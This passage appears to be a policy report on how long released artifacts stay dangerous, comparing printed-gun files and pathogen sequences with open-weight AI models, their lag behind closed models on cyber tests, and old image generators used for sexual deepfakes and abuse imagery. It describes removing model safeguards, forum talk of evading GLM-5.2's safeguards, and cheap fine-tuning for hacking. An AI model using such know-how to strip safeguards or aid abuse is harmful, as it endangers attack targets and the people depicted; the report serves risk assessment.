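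Other counts are harder to interpret. In October 2026 police in Canterbury, New Zealand, raided a house and said they had seized more than 300 items. The Otago Daily Times' *‘Consequences could be devastating’* (2026) reported "hundreds of 3D-printed guns". But New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) lists only five fully working printed guns. Most of the other items were parts, including 64 springs. Police Scotland (2025) counted two printed firearms between 2020 and 2025, in a search that included imitations and toys. The Home Office could not say how many crimes people had committed with printed guns, because official statistics do not separate these guns from other firearms.

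| Source | What it counted | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everytown | Printed guns that police recovered in crimes in the same 20 US cities | 32 in 2020, 325 in 2024 | Officers may have become better at recognising them |
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | Cases in news, police and expert reports, 2014 to August 2023 | 186 cases, shots fired in 8 | Police and media choose what to report |
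| UNIDIR | Extremists' involvement with printed weapons, January 2017 to August 2025 | At least 52 incidents | Involvement need not mean an attack |
| Police Scotland | Recovered items, including imitations and toys, 2020 to 2025 | 2 | Too few to show a trend |
| New Zealand Police | Guns, parts and ammunition from one raid | Over 300 items, 5 working printed guns | Parts far outnumber guns |

Better detection explains some of the increase. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that police began to publish more reports about printed guns in 2021, which brought more media attention. The researchers also started collecting cases that year, so they may have missed older reports that had since disappeared. Guns handed in voluntarily can also inflate the count. One man wrote online that he had earned $21,000 in gift cards from an American buyback, a programme that pays people to give up weapons, by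 handing in guns and parts printed for that purpose. The material had cost about $50.

Everytown's figures are less open to this objection because they cover the same 20 cities every year, and total recoveries of crime guns were falling. But an officer who had never heard of printed guns in 2020 could have recorded one as a kit gun or a toy. Detection would have had to improve about tenfold to explain the whole rise, and there is good reason to expect a real increase because designs improved and printers became cheaper. Some of the growth is probably real, but nobody can say how much.

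None of these counts measures the harm that the files add. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often people fire the guns, whom they hurt, and what weapon each person would have used otherwise. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another group that campaigns against gun violence, told NPR that printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. This suggests that some makers cannot easily get an ordinary gun and might have no gun without the file. Others could have bought one illegally. Recorded firearms offences in England and Wales fell by 16% in the year to June 2025, according to the Home Office, and New York had record-low shootings in the first part of 2026 while its police were finding more printed guns. Both trends have many causes, but they make it unlikely that printed guns have yet had a large effect on gun violence in either place.

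### How published pathogen sequences differ

Like gun files, the published genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria cannot be withdrawn. Scientists published the complete sequence of a smallpox virus in 1993, and made-to-order DNA has become far cheaper since then. Turning a sequence into a working pathogen still takes specialist skills and equipment, but cheaper synthesis removes one obstacle, much as cheaper printers do for guns.

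A published virus sequence differs from a gun file because people can become immune to the disease. A vaccine acts somewhat like a software patch, protecting one person at a time without changing the sequence. That defence can lapse. Countries had stopped routine smallpox vaccination by the 1980s, after the disease had disappeared, so most people born since then have no protection. The harm someone could do with the virus therefore grew for decades, for reasons unrelated to the published sequence. Governments keep stocks of vaccine, which could limit the damage if they distributed it in time.

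Suppliers also matter more for DNA than for printed guns. Far fewer companies make DNA to order than sell printers and plastic, so screening orders can stop an attempt if all the suppliers do it and buyers cannot easily make the DNA themselves.

### Which artifacts stay dangerous as long as copies exist

The most important condition for a released artifact to stay dangerous is that nobody can repair or protect its target on a large scale. This is true of human bodies and bullets, but not of Windows computers, which can be patched. For diseases, it depends on whether a vaccine exists and people have had it.

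An artifact also keeps its harmful value longer if the other things its users need have many lawful uses and many sellers. A kit gun loses much of its harmful value when its supplier closes, and a DNA sequence loses some when suppliers screen orders. A gun file would lose little in either case, because ordinary shops sell most of what a maker needs. Each person who solves a problem and posts the answer also makes success more likely for the next maker, and police cannot recall either the file or that knowledge.

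Printable gun files can stay usable for years and still have only a small effect. UNIDIR wrote in June 2026, thirteen years after the Liberator's release, that printed weapons remained on the periphery of the illegal arms trade. For most criminals in most places, an ordinary gun is still easier to get or works better.

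## How quickly stronger models replace an open model

People moved from the Liberator to better designs over several years. Open-weight AI models replace one another much faster, and the strongest was overtaken several times in 2026. How soon a model falls behind depends on whether it is compared with closed models or other open ones.

### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure an open model's lag behind closed models by testing it on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and finding the first closed model that did equally well. The lag is the number of months between the two release dates.

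GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is a simple example. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran it on nine benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. The lag is therefore 187 days, or about six months.

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and assumes that:

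chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. The ability and difficulty values are those that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On the scale in CAISI's charts, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%.

These scores have margins of error, so researchers have to decide what counts as catching up. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted the open model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 after about 14 months. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, but the difference was not statistically significant. A stricter rule would have given a longer lag.

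The release date can be ambiguous too. For someone who wants to avoid safeguards, the relevant date is when the weights become available, which can be later than the launch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

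Each lag measures how long ago closed models were as good as the best open model is now. Open developers could take more or less time than that to match today's closed models.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one general score. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when open and closed models had reached the same scores since January 2023. It estimated that open models reached them 3.5 months later on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely. Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

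In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag again with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model to have the higher score. Changing this rule affects the estimate more than the apparent increase since October, so the two estimates are weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

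Cyber abilities matter more directly for misuse. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually took a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

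AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it came out. AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

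CAISI used different cyber tests and also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6. The agreement between two government bodies makes the four-month figure for shorter tasks fairly convincing.

In October 2026, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe these as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that the gap is counted back from October. If so, it includes the seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights, and the lag at release was closer to five months. AISI counted from the open model's release, so its estimate and Epoch's may differ less than they seem to.

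| Source | What the tests covered | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General abilities | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General abilities | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | A long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
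| CAISI | General abilities | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI warned that its result might not hold for the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 gives an early indication. CAISI measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into exploits. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Z.ai's own figures of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 54% for GLM-5.3. CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, close enough to Z.ai's figure to allow a rough comparison between the two sets of results. On this test, an open model passed GPT-5.5 about four months after GPT-5.5's release and came close to Mythos Preview within five months of that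 model's release.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can read the tasks in public benchmarks. The answers may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may adjust a model until it does well on those tasks. If this happens more with open models, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

Private benchmarks do show longer lags. One way to measure a lag is to count the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. In 2026, contributors to an online forum applied this method to 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. By their measure, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January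 2025 and had grown since.

CAISI saw a similar difference with GLM-5.2. On a public benchmark of software repairs, the model scored 75%, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own software test, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

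Faulty hosting could be a more innocent explanation for some of these results, but not for the PortBench score. Testers often run an open model through an outside hosting company to keep private tasks away from the developer, and a faulty set-up there can lower the model's scores. CAISI instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

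A benchmark can also be too easy to reveal a lag. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and the three closed models all scored at least 95%. Someone who looked only at those results would conclude that open models had caught up.

The gap looks wider on long tasks than on short ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated company network as the earlier AISI tests. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

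Small differences in reliability build up over a long task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 93% chance of success at each step to finish one attempt in ten, and about 99% to finish seven in ten. On a test of single steps, those two models would score only about six percentage points apart.

The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion from its own long scenarios, which no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to security knowledge than to the reliability needed to sustain a long operation. AISI is more cautious about its own results because it has only a few simulated networks, and because a model that stops halfway may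 lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan.

The networks are also easier targets than many real ones, because nobody defends them and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Scores are therefore limited evidence about real attacks, but this applies to open and closed models alike.

Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results, and notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. The true gap in ability is therefore probably larger than the measured one. Attackers cannot use the withheld models, but the companies and their partners can use them to find flaws, which gives some defenders more time to prepare.

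The estimates most relevant to misuse are for cyber tasks, and they put the lag at roughly four to seven months in 2026. The lower end fits short tasks better, and the upper end fits long attacks, for which there is less evidence. These figures may not hold for biology or other dangerous subjects, and AISI says its results apply only to cyber abilities.

### How long one open model stays the strongest

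The lag doesn't show how soon a better open model will arrive. Someone who uses open models because closed ones refuse or monitor requests has a reason to switch whenever a stronger open model comes out, which happened every few weeks during 2026.

| Open model | Weights available | Next model to overtake it on cyber tests | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 53 |
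| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Kimi K3 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | None by 16 October | At least 49 |

The first three models stayed the strongest for an average of 42 days. GLM-5.3 has lasted longer. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported on 27 November that Moonshot AI had recently released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. Its size is not evidence enough that it is better at cyber tasks, but if it is, GLM-5.3 was the strongest for at most 91 days.

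The dates are more certain than the ranking of the models. AISI chose V4-Pro because it was a candidate for the strongest open cyber model at its release, but its weak result on the simulated network leaves some doubt about whether it was the strongest. Another strong open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, had also come out four days earlier.

The ranking of open models also depends on the test. *GLM-5 Scales Up* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, first among open models on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5 scored 146.6 and the slightly older Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, but their margins of error overlap widely. In August, GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on the Intelligence Index but led on Epoch AI's cyber index. A criminal looking for software flaws therefore had a reason to switch to GLM-5.3, but one writing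 fraudulent messages might not have.

How much an attacker gains by switching also varies. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. But neither average is close to the end of the attack, and Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models produced such exploits for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

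A new model can also be attractive because it is cheaper. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a cost of $0.68 per task on the Intelligence Index for GLM-5.3 and $0.84 for Kimi K3, which had the same score. But a stronger model can also cost more. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 38 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. The extra attempts would help with a task that V4-Pro sometimes completes, but not with one it can never complete.

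Switching takes little effort for people who rent computing power. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how several American hosting companies offered Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot AI published the weights. These companies' customers could change models without buying new equipment or downloading anything.

An open model's lag behind closed models and its time as the strongest open model can change independently. If closed developers stopped releasing new models for six months, the lag would shrink, but open models could keep overtaking one another at the same rate. If open developers instead released one very strong model a year, it could remain the strongest open model for twelve months while falling further behind closed models. GLM-5.2 was about four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability at release, and it was the strongest open model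 for only 41 days.

### When the same abilities reach home computers

The strongest open models are free to download but too big for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory. A top gaming graphics card from 2025 has 32 gigabytes, so the model would need at least seven cards. Most users of these models have to rent computers or pay a hosting company, which might notice what they are doing.

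Smaller models later match the abilities of large ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding by Epoch AI researchers that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI models from a year earlier or less. Developers learn to get more ability out of fewer parameters, and a new, smaller model replaces the large one.

An ability may therefore appear first in a closed model, then in a large open model four to seven months later, and in a model that runs on a home computer within about a year of the closed one. If this pattern held for Mythos Preview, a home computer could run a model of similar ability by about April 2027. That date is uncertain because Epoch AI's finding predates the 2026 jump in cyber abilities and concerns general performance. Models that run on home computers could take longer to match Mythos Preview on long attacks, since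 even large open models are further behind on those.

The last stage can increase the number of attempts without raising the best available capability, because people no longer need an account, a payment or an internet connection.

### What an open model loses when a better one appears

How soon a stronger model replaces an open one depends on the computing power available to the user. Someone who rents computing power could have moved from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 in July. A group with its own machines might have had room for GLM-5.2 but not for Kimi K3, which is almost four times as large. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 reached the same general level with fewer parameters. For that group, GLM-5.2 might have remained the best choice for 73 days, until GLM-5.3 came out, rather than for the 41 days before Kimi K3's release.

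An open model's abilities stay the same as stronger models overtake it. GLM-5.2 scored about 24% on ExploitBench in June. By late July it was 8 percentage points behind Kimi K3, and by late August it was 30 points behind GLM-5.3, going by Z.ai's figures. It would still score about 24% if tested again today, and anyone who found it good enough in June can still get the same help from it.

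## Old models can stay in use or become more dangerous

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for cyber work for only 41 days. Image generators can stay in use far longer. In November 2024, people who made child sexual abuse images with AI still relied mostly on versions of a model from October 2022. In early 2026, that model's family was the most common one used to make the fake sexual pictures on one large forum.

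### An image generator from 2022

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 brought nearly photorealistic image generation to the public in April 2022. OpenAI kept the model closed, filtered sexual images out of its training data, blocked requests for explicit pictures and suspended suspicious users. In August, Stability AI released the weights of a rival model, Stable Diffusion. It came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could easily turn the filter off.

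*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of real individuals, but within months of Stable Diffusion's release, communities had formed to make such images with it. The two models came out four months apart and both could produce realistic pictures, so the difference in misuse was probably due more to OpenAI's safeguards than to what the models could do.

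The AI company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child protection technology, found offenders using it in 2023. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that the model was still the most popular starting point in dark-web communities two years after its release. Offenders mostly used versions that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual images.

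In September 2024, a researcher announced that the original copy of version 1.5 was gone from Hugging Face. Thorn thinks Runway probably removed it. Other sites still offered the model, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, so copies were evidently available there again. Many of those downloads were probably for lawful uses, but the removal did little to limit access to the model.

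The most recent measurements come from a board on the website 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images of someone they know or admire. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from January to March 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. Using a commercial detector, they estimated that the Stable Diffusion family made 42.4% of the fully synthetic pictures and that Flux, a newer open model from August 2024, made 15.3%.

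Cui and colleagues don't report how many of these pictures came from version 1.5, but they do report the share made with SDXL, a 2023 member of the family, separately for celebrities and for other people. Together, those figures imply that SDXL made roughly 25% to 28% of the pictures, which leaves 14% to 17% for all other versions of Stable Diffusion, including 1.5. Version 1.5 was therefore probably no longer the leading model on this board by 2026, though it may still have been among the offenders Thorn studied.

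The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse material. The foundation is a British charity that finds such material and has it removed from the internet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and an update to the *International AI Safety Report* published before the second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) both call modified open image generators the most common tools for this purpose. The three findings are not independent, because Stephen Casper worked on the last two publications, and Casper and colleagues cite the foundation's earlier research.

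### Why people keep using old image generators

Once a fake picture is realistic enough to humiliate someone, a better generator adds little to the harm. Many pictures were already that realistic some time ago. Thorn judged 82.8% of the AI-made abuse images in its 2024 sample to be photorealistic. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened.

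A newer generator can be less useful to an offender than an older one. Version 1.5 was trained on explicit pictures of adults, ordinary pictures of children and some images of actual abuse, which is partly why Thorn considers it an unusually high risk. If a developer keeps such material out of the training data, the next model may make better pictures in general but be less useful for abuse, at least until someone trains it further.

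Privacy is another reason old models stay in use. On the dark-web forums that the Internet Watch Foundation monitors, offenders warn one another that online AI services may keep records traceable to them. Some forums ban members who use services such as xAI's Grok to make abuse images. A model run on the offender's own computer leaves no records with a provider, and the older image generators run on modest hardware. SDXL runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while GLM-5.3, a language model, needs at least 217 gigabytes.

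Other people are less cautious about being monitored. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Fear of monitoring therefore keeps people on open models only if they expect the provider to notice and act. Many people will use a closed service with weak safeguards because it requires no technical skill.

Users have also made many add-ons for the older generators. Someone can train a small file that lets a generator make images of a particular person, then share it with others. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and most were add-ons of this kind. By the end of 2024, people had downloaded these models almost 15 million times in total. In a smaller sample the researchers checked by hand, 96% of the models of real people depicted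 women.

An add-on generally works only with the generator it was made for or a close relative, so anyone who switches to an unrelated generator loses the whole collection until somebody remakes it. Add-ons seem to affect which generator people use. In the 4chan data, SDXL made 36.4% of the pictures of celebrities but only 18.2% of the pictures of other people, a difference Cui and colleagues attribute to the many celebrity add-ons for SDXL.

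These collections are as hard to remove as the generators themselves. When Civitai banned models of real people, its users saved more than 5,000 of them and reuploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Almost all the sexual models that 4chan users linked to were on a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models shared there at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

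### Old language models in criminal chatbots

Some criminals also use older language models. *Malla* (2024), a study of chatbot services built for malicious purposes, found two that used Pygmalion-13B, an open model popular for role-play, and one that used a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, was better than either at writing malicious code and phishing emails. OpenAI withdrew Davinci-003 in January 2024, but anyone who has a copy of the weaker open models can still use them.

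10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software, that use or recommend language models without safeguards. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as openly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could have both lawful and harmful uses. One person had published a hacking assistant and a malware generator that both run on a modified version of Mixtral, an open model from December 2023.

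The people who build these projects seem to care more about convenience than about how strong a model is. 30% of the projects used a single family of modified models, mainly because a popular program for running AI at home can install it with one command. Programmers also have little reason to replace the model in a tool that already works.

Criminals also help one another get started. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 32 listings on three underground forums about models without safeguards. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals had been paying for. A newcomer who runs such a substitute has no account that a seller can close and no price that a seller can raise.

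None of these studies measured how much crime the chatbots caused. A project on GitHub may have no users, and a forum member who asks about a model may never commit a crime with it. The studies do show that people keep building tools on language models far behind the best, and find those tools good enough to share.

### What counts of modified models measure

Researchers have found thousands of open models without safeguards, but their totals differ because they counted different things.

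| Source | What it counted | Number | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Language models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471, plus 8,164 compressed copies | An AI model sorted the results, and nobody measured its error rate |
| Lin and colleagues | Language models without adequate safeguards | 11,598 | Includes copies, and models that never had safeguards |
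| Hawkins and colleagues | Image models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, November 2022 to December 2024 | 34,439 | Some may not be for sexual images |

Mistral-7B-v0.1 was the most popular model in Lin and colleagues' count, with more than 19 million downloads. Its developer released it without safeguards, and many people download models like this to train them for their own lawful purposes. 10a Labs used a narrower definition and found fewer original models, but it also counted the compressed copies that let people run a model on an ordinary computer. It found 2.4 copies for each original, usually under a different person's account, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

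The number of modified models can grow without a matching increase in use, because one model that installs easily is more useful to someone who wants a working chatbot than hundreds that don't. A free tool that appeared in late 2025 automated the removal of safeguards, and the number of new modified originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. New GitHub projects using such models also increased, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025, but that number had already begun to climb in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install.

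### How a model gains ability after its release

The file that a developer releases never changes, but people can write better software around it and run it on cheaper or faster computers. Printable gun files similarly gained value as printers improved. With AI models, users can also train the old file further to make a better one.

Abuse images became more realistic while version 1.5 was still the most popular starting point. Thorn judged about 66% of its sample of AI-made images to be photorealistic in June 2023 and 82.8% in its later update. Newer generators may have contributed, but offenders were probably also getting better results from version 1.5 through further training and better techniques.

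Targeting a particular person also became easier. At first, people who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real individuals mostly chose celebrities. In September 2022, researchers released a method for teaching a generator someone's appearance from three to five photographs. By 2026, according to Cui and colleagues, offenders needed only one. This puts anyone with a picture online at risk. On the 4chan board, 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities.

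Cui and colleagues contrast that figure with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that offenders have shifted towards targeting ordinary people. The real shift is probably smaller than the difference between the two figures, because one of the main sites in the earlier research, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule.

For video, the researchers found an online guide to Wan 2.1, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. The guide explains how to cut the time it takes to make a short clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to 5. The author wrote it for general use, but it works equally well for abuse. The same model running on the same computer for 24 hours could make 288 clips instead of about 29.

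There is less evidence for language models. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that simple changes improved a model's performance on hacking tasks by 40%. The work took eight hours on a specialised AI processor and cost less than $36. The methods required no expert knowledge, because a hacking exercise has a clear test of success. The model can try many approaches, and the user can keep the ones that work or train the model on them. The paper notes that real attackers could go further, for instance by giving the model web access.

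A gain of 40% is large for $36 but small compared with the differences between successive models in 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome into exploits. Nobody has shown that the same relative gain would apply there, but if it did, the score would rise to about 34%. That is slightly above the 32% that Kimi K3 scored without such help, and far below the 54% that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. Someone who wanted to attack browsers would have gained much more by waiting ten weeks for GLM-5.3.

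Cheaper computing also helps an old model, because its user can afford more attempts. If each attempt at a task has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^n

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 87%. The same budget pays for a hundred attempts instead of ten if computing becomes ten times cheaper. Repeated attempts work best when failures have no consequences, as when someone generates a hundred pictures and keeps the most convincing. They work less well against a real company, where repeated failures may alert the defenders.

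### When people move to newer models

People do take up new models, sometimes very quickly. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By about the end of that year, people had downloaded the Flux models of real people in Hawkins and colleagues' sample 722,000 times and the Stable Diffusion ones 759,000 times. Yet more than a year later, the Stable Diffusion family still made almost three times as many of the 4chan pictures as Flux. Many users seem to have added Flux without giving up Stable Diffusion.

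Video has changed much faster, because Stable Diffusion makes still pictures and users who wanted realistic video needed another model. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Even if analysts became better at finding them, that is unlikely to explain a more than 260-fold increase. On the 4chan board in early 2026, the video model Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. A new model had made a new kind of abuse practical for many more people, while abuse using still pictures continued.

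Hackers have also shown interest in newer models. About a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). An analyst at another company said criminals could now build their own chatbots with GLM-5.2 and stop buying access from one another. But the GuidePoint consultant said many of the AI-made exploits and malware found so far were not very good, so interest in a stronger model had not yet led to much better attacks.

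The people who remove safeguards also follow new releases. 10a Labs found that the share of new uploads based on Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The company found no sign that these people preferred Chinese models as such, and suggests that they chose Qwen because it had become widely used. Old and new models without safeguards are therefore both available, and the people building applications have been slower to switch to the new ones. The company's data end in March 2026, too early to show whether hackers adopted GLM-5.2.

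### Which harms depend on newer models

Newer models make the least difference to an old model's harmful value when the harm requires a fixed level of ability that the old model already has. Sexual still images are the clearest case. The person pictured cannot install anything that stops the generator from working, and the image harms them even if a later model could have made a sharper one. Simple phishing messages and scam scripts are probably similar, since criminals were already using models from 2023 to write them. The evidence for these is weaker because nobody has measured how well they work compared with ones from newer models.

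A newer model matters most when older ones fail at the task or when the target keeps improving. For example, Mozilla fixes the browser flaws found with existing models, so an attacker who keeps using the same model to look for unknown flaws in the latest version will find fewer and fewer. Someone who wants to break into a company that runs current software therefore has a strong reason to replace GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. A criminal who reuses published exploits against neglected machines has much less reason to switch, because an older model may be able to adapt a known attack.

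A harm can also move from one group to the other. Before 2025, realistic abuse videos were rare and a better model made a large difference. If Wan is now good enough for most people who make them, it could stay in use for years after stronger video models appear, as Stable Diffusion has for pictures.

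## Whether defences adapt before and after a release

A patch stops exploits of one flaw, but attackers can use a model like GLM-5.3 to look for others. To reduce the model's harmful value, defenders have to fix many of the flaws it could find, or change their systems so that a single flaw is less useful to an attacker.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that outside researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox, the walled-off area that handles web pages, by tampering with basic objects in the more privileged part of the browser. Mozilla's engineers locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. When they later used AI models to search Firefox for flaws, the logs showed many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the change blocked. The change works against any model that tries this route, including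 future ones.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publishing dangerous knowledge helps both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent misuse, so the effect on safety depends on which group gains more. Attackers gain little if they would soon have had the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings in more people to work on a defence, if a good defence exists, and if it is easy to spread.

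Software flaws often meet the conditions that favour defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, and that publication might not favour defenders in the same way in AI. For example, a tool for making fake photographs exploits people's trust in photographs, which nobody can patch.

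An open model that is good at hacking falls somewhere in between. Defenders can use it to find flaws and write fixes, which is a large gain. But it also helps attackers whom closed models would have refused or reported, and the fixes can take months to reach everyone.

### Adaptation and the preparation window

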